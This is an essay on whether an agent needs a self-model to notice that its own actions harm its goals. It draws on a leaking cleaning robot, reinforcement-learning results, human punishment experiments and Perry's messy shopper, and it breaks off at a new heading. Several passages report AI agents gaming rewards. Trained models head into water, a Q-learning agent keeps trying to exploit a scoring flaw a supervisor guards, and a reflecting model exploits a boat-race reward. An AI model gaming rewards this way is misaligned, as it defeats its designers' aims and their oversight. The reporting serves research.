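# Whether an agent needs a model of itself to understand that its own actions harm its goals

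## What counts as understanding that an action harms one's own goal

An agent can work towards a goal and, by the same actions, make that goal harder to reach. Philosophy of mind, psychology and the theory of artificial agents all bear on what the agent would need in order to notice this. Proposed requirements range from a bare record of which actions turned out badly, to a model of oneself, to general intelligence and consciousness. Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which different authors use for different abilities. A simple invented case helps to distinguish them.

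Every morning, a floor-cleaning robot in an office leaves its dock, looks for wet patches and mops them up. Its water tank has a cracked seam that drips as the robot drives. Most of the puddles it finds come from this leak, and it makes new ones while it mops. By evening the floor is wetter than it would have been if the robot had stayed in its dock.

### The terms

The robot is an *agent* because it takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions in pursuit of a *goal*, in this case a dry floor. Designers often express a goal as a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step. Suppose this robot gets one point for every minute the floor is dry and none otherwise. Its *policy* is its rule for what to do in each situation, such as mopping when there is a wet patch ahead. Its *world model*, if it has one, is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. A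 table of numbers can serve as a world model. Some agents have a policy but no world model.

The *value* of a situation or an action is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with later amounts discounted. If r₀ is the expected reward in the present minute, r₁ in the next, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose that the floor is dry one minute in four if the robot keeps mopping without fixing the leak, and that a repair takes ten minutes, during which the floor is wet, and keeps it dry afterwards. Mopping then has the value 0.25/(1−γ), and repairing has the value γ¹⁰/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, these values are 25 and about 90, so the robot should go for the repair. At γ = 0.8, they are 1.25 and about 0.54, so it should keep mopping. The two values are equal at a γ of roughly 0.87.

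A *self-defeating action* makes the agent's own goal less likely to be achieved than an available alternative would. The patient robot's continued mopping is self-defeating because the repair is available. If the robot had no better option, continuing to mop would be unfortunate but not self-defeating. A *self-destructive action* is a self-defeating action that harms the goal by damaging or ending the agent, as when the drip runs into the robot's electronics and permanently disables it. This definition excludes sacrifice, as when a robot ruins its motors by wedging itself under a burst pipe but keeps the floor dry, because the action serves the robot's goal.

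The harm must be to the agent's own goal. A second robot, identical except that it earns a point for each puddle it mops, benefits from the leak because it has more puddles to mop. Its owner may find this absurd, and its maker may have meant to reward something else, but the robot has overlooked nothing, and the fault is in its goal. The two robots could behave alike for months. One way to tell them apart is to add the leak to both world models and offer each robot a repair. The robot with the dry-floor goal should accept, and the one rewarded for mopping should refuse. This test can mislead, because a dry-floor robot with a discount factor of 0.8 will also refuse, even though it has all the facts. A dry-floor robot that stores the new fact but cannot connect it to its plans will refuse too, and it is the only one of these robots that fails to understand that the leak harms its goal.

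### Avoiding, predicting, grasping

An agent may avoid an action that harms its goal, predict the harm, or understand that its own action causes the harm and why. In people, these abilities tend to occur together, so it is easy to take one as proof of another.

An agent can avoid harming its goal without predicting the harm. Suppose the seam opens only once the pump is warm, after twenty minutes of driving, and the manufacturer limited every outing to fifteen minutes to spare the battery. This robot never leaks, and to an onlooker it seems to turn for home just in time. But it does not represent water leaving a tank or compare one outing with another.

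An agent can predict a harm without understanding its cause. Suppose the robot keeps a log of puddles and learns that they begin to appear at nine. The forecast is excellent because the robot sets out at nine, but its model doesn't include its own driving. It might reasonably respond to the forecast by filling its tank to the brim at five to nine, which would make the floor wetter, so better prediction would have made the robot less likely to avoid the harm.

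This model lacks the *action-outcome contingency*, which is how much an outcome depends on whether an agent takes a given action. One can write it as the probability of a puddle if the robot drives minus the probability of a puddle if it stays docked. The log has no data for estimating the second probability, because the robot has never stayed docked at nine.

A robot that stayed in some mornings would learn that its driving makes puddles, and could then keep the floor drier by staying in, but it would not know why driving has this effect. If its model also included the cracked tank, the robot could instead go out with the tank empty or have the seam patched. Even then, the model might trace the puddles to "the machine with the cracked tank" without identifying that machine as the robot itself. The robot would then lack what philosophers call a first-person belief, a belief about oneself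 held as being about oneself.

An agent can also understand, in some sense, that its action harms its goal without changing what it does. A robot's world model could contain a complete and correct account of the leak, but if the robot runs on a fixed policy that never uses that account, it will keep dripping.

### How high to set the bar

The least demanding standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued throughout his career that competence does not need comprehension. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) quoted a hostile critic of Darwin, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepted the description and added Alan Turing's counterpart, that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. His example from nature is the cuckoo chick, which pushes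 its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more food. The chick does not need to know the reason for this behaviour, though a biologist can easily see it. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" because neither the animal nor natural selection represents them. The robot's fifteen-minute limit would have a free-floating rationale if the manufacturer had tried a hundred time limits and kept the one that left the driest floors, without asking why it worked.

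Dennett also sorted minds into four deliberately oversimplified types, which the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck (2018) describes in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*. Darwinian creatures run on instinct, Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error, Popperian creatures first try actions out in an internal model, and Gregorian creatures have many models and can think about which one suits the case and which ones conflict. On Dennett's view, even a Popperian creature need not comprehend the model it uses. Clatterbuck sees a difficulty in explaining what selects the winning action if the creature does not check the model's output by acting and nobody inside it judges that output.

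Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, answered with what he admitted was a sketch. He suggested that simple Popperian creatures rank their options by an immediate emotional reaction. His example is a rat that learns in a single trial to avoid a smell. The rat gains much of what a predictive model would give it, but it is easy to trick because it relies so heavily on the smell. It has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model." The robot could have a similar substitute in a circuit that turns it back whenever its underside gets damp, which would work until somebody else spilled coffee. The weakness of the lowest bar is that such substitutes break down when conditions change, even though comprehension may be, as Dennett put it, "almost always optional" for getting by in familiar conditions.

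A stricter standard requires the ability to cope with such changes. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, reports that many philosophers of science think scientists want more from inquiry than true beliefs. One influential account of what else they want starts with explanation. Woodward (1997) holds that a good explanation shows that an event was to be expected and also answers "what if things had been different" questions, by showing how the event would have changed under other conditions. These changes in conditions are interventions, which alter a single factor from outside in a way that can affect the result only through that factor. Grimm turned this into an account of what goes on in the person who understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), this person has a "mobile" map of causes and can anticipate how changing one element would change the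 others or leave them unchanged. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one.

Applying this standard to the robot means asking it three questions: would there be puddles if it stayed docked at nine, would there be puddles if it drove with an empty tank, and would a second robot with a sound tank leave puddles? A robot that predicts puddles from the time of day wrongly answers yes to the first. A robot that has learned that the puddles depend on its driving, but knows nothing of the tank, gets the first right and the second wrong. A robot whose model includes the crack can answer all three. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and an outsider can measure it.

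Being told that an action harms one's goal is not enough to understand that it does. Alison Hills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, requires "cognitive control", the ability to draw inferences from the connection between a fact and the reason for it. A technician could type "you make puddles because your tank leaks" into the robot's memory, and the robot could print the sentence on request but still fill its tank at five to nine. Other philosophers, among them Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa, reply that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities, so understanding needs no special mental abilities. If they are right, the test stays the same, but passing it shows ordinary knowledge.

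Some philosophers hold that understanding also requires conscious experience. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) describes Jane, who has smoked for fifteen years and is fully informed of the dangers. She quits when a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer. She had learned nothing that should have changed her estimate of her own risk, so Bourget concludes that she came to grasp what she had merely believed. On the inferential theory, to grasp a thought is to have it suitably connected to one's other thoughts and intentions. Bourget prefers the phenomenal theory, on which grasping consists at least partly in conscious experience. McSweeney defends a related account in *Why Mary left her room*, and also notes that beliefs often leave people unmoved until they experience them in some way.

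Bourget has two main complaints against the inferential theory. The first is that it cannot specify how many inferences are enough. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so if grasp were the share of consequences drawn, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero. This is a real problem for a general theory, but less of one for self-defeating action, where the only inferences that matter are about which available actions would leave the floor drier. His second complaint is that inference does not suffice. A person can do many calculations with the volume of the sun, 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and have no real sense of how big it is.

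That may well be true of the sun, but it is doubtful in Jane's case. Bourget grants that an emotion can change behaviour directly, without improving grasp, and asks the reader to suppose that this is not what happens to Jane. Because he stipulates this, her case cannot be evidence for it. He also notes that the only inferences Jane lacked were those leading from her thoughts to her intentions. An inferential theorist can say that this missing link was her whole problem. The robot with the correct world model and a policy that does not respond to it lacks the same link, and an engineer could install it without taking a view on whether the robot experiences anything.

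In *Phenomenal Grounds of Epistemic Value*, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggests that understanding why something happened is plausibly a matter of knowing what caused it, which would not require consciousness. A separate kind of understanding, such as seeing a basketball beside an apple seed as a model of the sun and the earth, may require it. Kriegel assembles five arguments on behalf of consciousness and says he is sympathetic to two, but the argument from understanding is not one of them. On this division, the robot could understand why the floor is wet and still lack something that a person has. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (2022) describes a broader objection, that computers manipulate symbols and never interpret them, so the robot would fail whatever it answered. Because that objection rules out understanding in any computer, it cannot help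 to decide what an agent must represent in order to notice self-inflicted harm.

### What a self-model is a model of

A *self-model* is the part of an agent's model that represents the agent itself. The term covers several things that an agent could have separately, and the robot could go wrong if it lacked any of them.

| Self-model of | In the robot | A mistake it could make without it |
|---|---|---|
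| Body | The tank holds two litres and has a crack along the rear seam | It looks for the leak in the ceiling |
| Identity | The machine with the cracked tank is this one | It reports the faulty machine and goes back to mopping |
| Future policy | At nine tomorrow it will go out, whatever it plans tonight | It puts off the repair until noon, counting on a morning in the dock |
| Reasoning | Its forecasts rest on the clock and leave out its driving | It goes on trusting the forecasts |
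| Performance | Its leak sensor misses one drip in three | It takes a quiet sensor as proof of a sound tank |

A model of one's own performance belongs to what psychologists call *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes.

A self-model is *reflective* if it represents the agent's own goals and reasoning and the agent can use it to assess them. Both conditions are necessary. If the robot writes a full trace of its calculations to a file that only the engineers open, it has a record of its reasoning but can't use it. The step up to reflection resembles one that the philosopher John Greco illustrates with a fuel gauge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A driver who reads the gauge is normally thinking about the fuel, but she can also think about the gauge itself, and then she has a representation of a representation. Similarly, a robot that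 uses its nine o'clock forecast is thinking about puddles, but when it asks whether the forecast would hold on a day in the dock, it is thinking about the forecast itself. Dennett's Gregorian creatures do this habitually, and Clatterbuck thinks Dennett is probably right that only humans do it fully.

### Necessary, sufficient, useful

A self-model is *necessary* for an achievement if no agent could manage it without one, so a single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. The robot with the fifteen-minute limit is a counterexample for avoidance because it has no model of its body or of anything else. A self-model is *sufficient* if every agent with one succeeds. A perfect drawing of the cracked tank is not sufficient for grasping the harm if nothing in the robot connects the tank to the floor. A self-model is *useful* if it makes the achievement quicker, less resource-intensive or more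 reliable. A robot with a model of its tank might find the fault at the first drip, while a robot without one needs weeks of mornings in and out of the dock.

People easily mistake what is useful for what is necessary, especially when their evidence comes from a single species. If humans who lose some form of self-knowledge stop noticing the harm they do to themselves, that shows that humans rely on this self-knowledge to notice it, but a differently built agent might notice it in another way.

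Dennett called the question of how much an animal or a child must grasp before it counts as understanding "ill-motivated", and thought it better to trace how comprehension grows by degrees out of competence. This is sound advice for understanding in general. It applies less to narrower questions, such as whether an agent with no model of its own future choices can foresee that it will be mopping again at nine tomorrow, because we can check the answers.

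## Learning to avoid self-inflicted harm by trial and error

An agent can sometimes stop harming its own goal without learning how its actions cause the harm. To do this, it needs a record of how well each action has turned out and a rule for preferring the better ones. Research in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from reward, has made this idea precise enough to show when such a record is sufficient.

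### Two rules for learning from results

Suppose the floor-cleaning robot keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. The number Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the value of action a in situation s. After acting, the robot receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the entry for the action it has just taken. The rule that researchers call *Q-learning* makes this correction:

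Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds a prediction error. It is the gap between what the action now appears to be worth (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and what the table held before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, fixes how much of the gap the robot closes at once. Another rule, *Sarsa*, differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

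Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, whether or not it is the best one. The name SARSA comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose a robot earns one point for each dry hour in a ten-hour working day. Each day is a separate trial, so the update doesn't include the value of a next situation, and the two rules agree. Before the seam cracked, going out brought nine dry hours and staying in the dock brought five, so the table holds 9 and 5 for those actions. With the crack, going out brings only three. If α is 0.5, the entry for going out falls to 9 + 0.5 × (3 − 9) = 6 on the first evening and to 6 + 0.5 × (3 − 6) = 4.5 on the second. The entry for staying in is still 5, so the robot stays in on the third morning.

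The table doesn't represent water, a tank or the robot, but the difference between its two entries is an estimate of the action-outcome contingency, measured in dry hours. The robot can use it to tell whether the floor would be drier if it stayed in, but not whether it would be drier if it drove with an empty tank, because the table has no entry for that. One could call the table a very limited world model, since it predicts only the amount of reward, but researchers usually call learners of this kind "model-free".

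Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give conditions under which the values in tables like this one converge to the correct ones. The learner must keep trying every action in every situation forever, and its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. No real robot meets the first condition, but a robot can come close enough if the harm recurs often, follows soon after the action and leaves the robot able to try again.

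Delay slows learning. Suppose the leak does all its damage after noon. Before the crack, an outing brought three dry hours in the morning and six in the afternoon. Now it brings only the three in the morning. The first morning goes as usual, so the entry for going out stays at 9 that day, and only the afternoon entry drops, from 6 to 3. From the second day on, the lower afternoon value feeds back into the morning entry, which falls to 7.5, then 6, then about 4.9. The robot gives up its outings on the fifth morning instead of the third, although the harm is just as large. Each further step between action and harm makes the learning take longer. If the robot's sensors also can't distinguish noon after an outing from noon after a morning in the dock, the loss counts against both choices and the robot never learns which one caused it.

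A robot that learns by trial and error can't learn about a rare harm until it happens. If the tank bursts on one outing in a hundred, the robot has a better than even chance of getting through sixty outings without a burst, during which the entry for going out reflects only the good days. Because of confounding, a robot can also learn to avoid a harmless action. An undamaged robot that happens to go out only when it rains will learn to stay in, because visitors' umbrellas wet the floor on the same days. It would have to go out on some dry days and stay in on some wet ones to find its mistake.

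An agent that learns by trial and error must suffer a harm to learn about it, so irreversible harm is the worst case. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small, board-like worlds for testing learning agents. In one of them, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island. Two leading programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow, both learned the route, but only after stepping into the water more than a hundred times. They could keep learning after these failures because each new attempt began with an intact robot.

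Even with unlimited new robots, the learner can only compare actions it has tried. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained small language models by reward on the same island. Each step loses a point, and both the goal and the water end the attempt. Drowning early lost fewer points than wandering about, so training reinforced it, and the models came to head straight for the water as if it were the goal. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, found the real goal reliably in one training run but not in the others. Drowning is self-destructive compared with a dry walk to the goal, but it was the best action among the attempts the learner had on record.

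### An action that spoils the agent's later behaviour

In these cases, actions do harm through their effects on the world. An action can also do harm by changing how the agent behaves afterwards, in which case the one term that differs between Q-learning and Sarsa matters.

Leike and colleagues also built a world for this case, called "whisky and gold". The agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the attempt, and loses a point for each step. A flask of whisky worth 5 points is on the way. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk, but after drinking it has little control over its moves.

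Suppose the flask is one step ahead, the gold is three steps beyond it, and the way round takes six steps. Going round is worth 50 − 6 = 44. Drinking brings 5 − 1 = 4, and walking steadily from there would add 50 − 3 = 47, for a total of 51. A drunken walk that takes forty steps on average adds only 10, for a total of 14. Q-learning values drinking at about 51 because its update always uses the value of the best next move, even when the agent lurched sideways instead. Sarsa uses the value of the move the agent made, lurches included, so its estimate is about 14. Both methods are right about where the gold is, but Q-learning is wrong about how the agent will move after drinking.

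Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow with each update for a million steps. With the Q-learning update, the agent drank from the flask, and with the Sarsa update, it learned to walk around it. They attributed the difference to Sarsa being *on-policy*, meaning that it evaluates the policy the agent follows, while Q-learning is *off-policy* and evaluates the best policy the agent could follow. They also noted that the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the flask if its update added up three steps of real reward before using its estimate of the best next move, apparently because the rewards received after drinking corrected that estimate.

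That explanation was incomplete. Langlois and Everitt reran the task on a smaller grid, where drunken moves tended to lead away from the goal, and trained four kinds of learner for a hundred million steps. Q-learning drank the whisky. So did one version of Sarsa, even though it is on-policy, because it updates its estimates using the action its policy chose before the whisky altered it. A version that uses the action actually carried out avoided the whisky, as did an evolutionary method, which keeps no table of action values and favours whole policies that earn more. Whether a learner avoids the whisky therefore depends on whether its estimate reflects the moves the agent actually makes.

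The same paper shows that the result depends on where the designer draws the line between agent and world. Q-learning accounts for the staggering, and so avoids the whisky, if the designer programs the staggering as something the world does to the agent's intended moves, but Q-learning doesn't account for it if the designer programs it as a change in the agent's own actions.

Langlois and Everitt also devised a task in which a Q-learning agent keeps harming itself even though the harm is prompt, repeated and survivable. The agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real. The real job gives 2 points for honest work and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A supervisor first simulates the agent's policy, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the real action with an abort, which loses 3 points. After ten million steps, in all one hundred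 training runs, the agent still chose the real job, tried to exploit the flaw, and lost points to the supervisor. Q-learning updates the value of the action carried out, so each loss lowers the value of aborting but not of exploiting, and the agent can go on harming itself indefinitely.

Sarsa learns to avoid the whisky without a model of its own future behaviour. Its entry for drinking is low only because the walks that followed were long. The entry could be the same if the whisky left the agent steady but made the floor slippery, since the table doesn't distinguish an unsteady agent from a slippery floor. The agent also has to get drunk many times before the entry is accurate, whereas an agent that could work out beforehand how an action would change its later choices, as formal studies of self-modification require, might never need to drink.

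Gallego (2026) later gave the task to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. The flask appeared as an "item" worth 5 points, with no mention of what it did. With a fixed prompt, both models took the item in every final-round attempt and scored about 1 point. In another condition, each model reviewed three attempts and their rewards, then wrote itself a rule for the next three. After one round of this, both models walked around the item and scored about 44. Only the written rule carried over between attempts, so it served the same purpose as the table, with a tiny fraction of the training.

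Three random seeds per condition is a small sample, and the same procedure made Claude do worse in a boat-racing task. Claude scored 10 points without reflection, but its median score was −5 after three rounds of reflecting on its reward. Gallego describes this as exploiting the reward at the expense of the designers' aim. The visible reward fell too, so the model also damaged the goal it was given.

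Çağatan and Zhao, by contrast, describe whisky and gold as nearly solved by models that weren't trained on it. Their models chose one step at a time and received no description of the rewards, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87, but the best possible score without drinking the whisky is 44 by Gallego's count and about 45 by theirs, so we can't conclude from the average alone that the model avoided the whisky.

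Even if an agent can learn by trial and error without a signal about its own condition, such a signal might speed up learning. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) gave Q-learning agents an estimate of whether they were in "pain", inferred from their own recent well-being score, and subtracted it from their reward. In a small grid where the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life, the best simple agent without the estimate spent about 1,590 steps at the food, and the best with it spent about 3,100. But a variant modelled on chronic pain spent about 4,140. In that variant, the observations are equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so the agent can't infer its state from them, and the estimate subtracts a nearly constant amount from its reward. The gain may therefore come from a steady incentive to try other actions, with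 accurate self-knowledge contributing little.

### People who cause their own losses and don't notice

Psychologists study this kind of learning as *punishment*, in which an unpleasant result makes an action less frequent. Some animals and people continue with punished actions, and the usual explanations are that they want the reward too much or mind the punishment too little. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel et al., 2019) tested both explanations in 48 rats by measuring how far punishment suppressed an action, how hard each rat worked for reward, and how much it feared a signal of punishment. Insensitivity to punishment was unrelated to fear or to how hard the rats worked for reward. The insensitive rats feared the unpleasant event but did not change the behaviour that caused it.

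Behaviour alone doesn't show why some rats keep doing what gets them punished. They may not notice what brings the punishment, or they may notice and be unable to hold back. The paper's title suggests the first explanation, though the team also describes these animals as "simply unable to change their behaviour". Researchers can ask people which it is, and the same laboratory later built a human version of the task.

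*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment using an online game called "Planets and Pirates". The researchers recruited 245 psychology students and analysed the 135 who passed attention checks. Players could click on either of two planets to trade, with a 50% chance of earning 100 points each time. After six minutes, the experimenters warned players about pirates, and a nine-minute punishment phase began. In this phase, clicking on one planet had a 20% chance of bringing a particular type of ship. The ship appeared 1.5 seconds after the click and attacked six seconds later, taking 20% of the player's points. Clicking on the other planet brought a different, harmless ship equally often. The experimenters didn't tell players which planet brought which ship. On half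 of the ships' visits, players could give up 50 points for a shield.

Clicking on the bad planet loses a player far more points than it earns. A player who had made thirty trades a minute would have about 9,000 points when the pirates arrived. One click in five on the bad planet triggers an attack that takes a fifth of her points, so, ignoring the shield, each click loses her 360 points on average and earns her 50.

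By the last three minutes, 43 players strongly preferred the safe planet and 92 showed no reliable preference. The two groups clicked equally often overall, but the 92 made no significant net gain during the punishment phase. They disliked the attacks as much as the others did and valued the rewards slightly less, which counts against the usual explanations that such people mind punishment less or want rewards more. Questionnaires on impulsivity, anxiety and personality did not distinguish the groups either.

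The two groups differed in what they believed about their own clicks. After each three-minute block, players used sliders to estimate how often each planet led to each ship, and how often each ship led to an attack. Both groups knew which ship was dangerous. The 43 also knew which planet brought it, while the 92 were much worse at this and more often named the wrong ship for a planet. Their beliefs were still consistent, because multiplying a player's planet-to-ship estimate by her ship-to-attack estimate gave a figure close to her separate estimate of how often the planet led to an attack. Players' beliefs about which planet caused attacks predicted their group with 84.7% accuracy, compared with about 68% for labelling everyone insensitive.

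All these players had general intelligence and a reflective self-model, since they could think about themselves, say what they liked and report their own beliefs. Yet two thirds of them kept making a choice that ruined their score. They lacked a particular fact about what their clicks caused, and self-consciousness does not supply facts of that kind. The table-keeping robot, by contrast, can learn to avoid a harm without a self-model. A self-model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding this kind of harm.

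### Being told

If players don't know which planet leads to the attacks, that should be easy to correct. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) repeated the game in three experiments. After the three punishment blocks, they showed players a screen explaining which planet brought the attacking ship. Players had to pass a short test on this before playing one more block under the same rules.

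An algorithm sorted the players by their clicks just before and just after the explanation. *Sensitive* players had already learned to avoid the bad planet. *Unaware* players began avoiding it only after the explanation. *Compulsive* players did not avoid it at either point, though some shifted a little. The team uses "compulsive" to describe the behaviour and makes no claim about its cause.

| Experiment | Players | What differed between players | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
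|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | Delay from click to ship: 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| 2 | 143 | Chance of a ship per click: 10%, 20% or 40% | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| 3 | 94 | 10% chance of a ship and 40% loss, or 40% chance and 10% loss | 33 | 39 | 22 |

Of the 404 players, 300 had not learned from experience to avoid the bad planet. The explanation changed the behaviour of 191 of them, and the other 109 carried on as before.

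The delay between click and ship made no detectable difference, even when the ship appeared at once. This is a little surprising, given how much delay slows a table-keeping learner, though the attack still came six seconds after the ship in every condition. Players whose clicks seldom brought a ship were less likely to learn from experience and more likely to end up in the compulsive group. Rarity still had this effect in the third experiment, where the rare attacks took four times as much as the common ones so that the average loss per click was the same. Rare harm is hard for any learner to detect, but these players had read the answer on a screen. Perhaps players rely less on an explanation when little in their own experience supports it.

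Some players fail to act on what they are told partly because they don't fully believe it. Compulsive players had passed the test, yet when they used sliders to rate the planets minutes later, they still blamed the safe planet for attacks more than other players did. They resemble the robot that can print the sentence about its leaking tank but still fills the tank at five to nine.

The rest of the gap seems to lie between belief and action. In all three groups, the more a player blamed a planet for the attacks, the less she liked it. Sensitive and unaware players also clicked less on planets they disliked, but compulsive players did not. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how knowledge connects to behaviour. But the sorting guarantees part of the result. The algorithm put players into the compulsive group because their clicks favoured neither planet,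 and clicks that hardly vary can't follow beliefs closely, whatever the cause.

Two years later, in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) extended the game beyond students to 267 players from 24 countries, aged 18 to 63. Players earned an hourly wage, and the top tenth won a £10 bonus. They read an explanation stating outright that their signals to one planet had been attracting pirate ships "that have been stealing your points!" Anyone who failed the test afterwards had to reread the page until they passed.

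The same three groups appeared. Zeng and colleagues attribute them to two problems. One is a mistake about what causes the punishment, which information can correct. The other is a failure to bring together what a player believes, what she values and what she does, which information does not correct. After each block, they asked players which split of clicks would have earned the most points, to compare each player's view of the best strategy with her behaviour. A single trend accounted for about 74% of the joint variation in beliefs, values, strategy and clicks among sensitive and unaware players, and for 57% among compulsive players. The restricted range of the compulsive players' clicks may also explain some of this difference.

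Six months later, 128 of the players returned, and their original groups predicted how they learned and chose the second time.

### Luck, self-report and what the players wanted

This last result matters because the game runs on chance, so two players with the same habits can see quite different evidence. If 10% of clicks on the bad planet brought a ship, about one player in eight would click there twenty times without seeing one. At 20%, about one in eighty-seven would. Some players who seemed unable to learn may have had little evidence to learn from. If luck were the whole explanation, though, a person's group should not predict anything six months later.

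The retest is still weaker evidence than it looks, because fewer than half of the players came back, and those who did had all read the explanation in the first session. The experimenters shuffled the colours and positions of the planets and the types of ship, so nobody could reuse the old answer. But a player who remembered that one planet had been bad would know what to look for, which could make some people's results look more stable than their ability to learn actually is.

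The self-reports are also open to doubt, because a player's slider might reflect her clicks instead of guiding them. Someone who has mostly clicked on the left planet, for example, might conclude that it must be the good one. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues defend the sliders by citing the close match between reports and behaviour in the 2021 study, but that match would arise either way. The explanation screen is better evidence because it changes what players know from outside, much as an intervention does in Woodward's account of explanation. Unaware players had not improved over the earlier blocks, and then they changed abruptly. Part of this pattern again comes from the grouping, which picked out exactly the players who changed at that point. These experiments also had no comparison group that played the extra block without the explanation. Still, it is hard to believe that 191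 people would have found the answer by themselves in the same three minutes. Some may have read the screen as an instruction to avoid the planet and complied without believing it, in which case the results would overstate the effect of the information.

It is hard to tell whether the compulsive players were defeating a goal of their own. The experimenters told everyone to collect as many points as possible, and the compulsive players rated the rewards and attacks much as the others did. But a student playing for course credit may also want to keep her hands busy or see what the pirates do next, in which case she loses nothing she cares about by clicking on both planets. The bonus in the 2025 study and the question about the best strategy make this less likely, but they don't rule it out. A player who names the safe planet as the best choice and keeps clicking the other may be failing to act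 on what she knows, or she may have stopped caring about the points.

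## Recognising that the one causing the harm is oneself

The players who kept clicking on the wrong planet didn't know what their clicks caused. An agent can also know what is causing a harm, and how, but carry on because it doesn't realise that it is itself the cause.

### The messy shopper

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him that he was making a mess. Perry pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, and the trail grew thicker with each lap, but he never caught up. Then he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped following the trail and rearranged the sack.

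If Perry's goal was a clean floor, the chase was self-defeating, because it spread more sugar than stopping would have. He understood the causes well enough. He knew that a torn sack leaves a trail and that the mess would end once the shopper dealt with it. What he lacked was a first-person belief. *Indexicals* are words such as "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in "I am making a mess" an essential indexical, because no other way of referring to him explains why he stopped. His argument has four steps:

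1. During the chase, Perry believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess.
2. He could have added any third-person description of that shopper, even the name "John Perry", and kept up the chase, provided he didn't believe that he was the person described.
3. When he came to believe "I am making a mess", he stopped and rearranged the sack.
4. The belief that changed his behaviour was therefore not a belief in any third-person description.

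Perry defends the second step by trying substitutes for "I". "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" seems to explain why he stopped, but only because listeners assume that he knows his own name. If he had taken himself for Charles de Gaulle, the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained it just as well. Longer descriptions have the same problem. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. If he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, the description would even be false, but he would still be right to think "I am making a mess".

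Seeing himself might not help either. Perry imagines seeing a man with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the counter and not recognising himself. He could point and correctly say "he is making a mess", and would then push his cart faster.

### Two gods who know every fact

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis tried to rule out the explanation that someone in Perry's position has only missed an ordinary fact, such as one about the supermarket. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes at length, has two gods who know everything that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, so neither could work out which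 god he was from what he saw. A god who found out which one he was would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

Lewis concluded that some beliefs consist in ascribing a property to oneself. To believe "I live on the tallest mountain" is to ascribe to oneself the property of living there. An ordinary claim about the world is true or false of a world w, but a property is true or false of an individual in a world. Call the gods a and b, and let T be the property of living on the tallest mountain. Then

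T(w, a) = true and T(w, b) = false

Each god knows both of these equations, but neither knows which letter stands for him.

Lewis's account makes conversation harder to explain. Torre and Weber point out in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that a shopper who hears Perry say "I am making a mess" should not ascribe the property of making a mess to herself, so Lewis must also explain what she does learn. Perry's own solution distinguishes what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads them all to look in their own carts, although each has a belief about a different person.

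The gods might be able to find out who they are by acting. Suppose one of them decides to throw nothing for a minute. If the thunderbolts stop and the manna keeps falling, he lives on the coldest mountain. But to work this out, he also has to know that the decision was his own, which he knows from having made it. A description of the world would include only the fact that one of the gods had decided to stop.

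### Two ways of thinking of one thing

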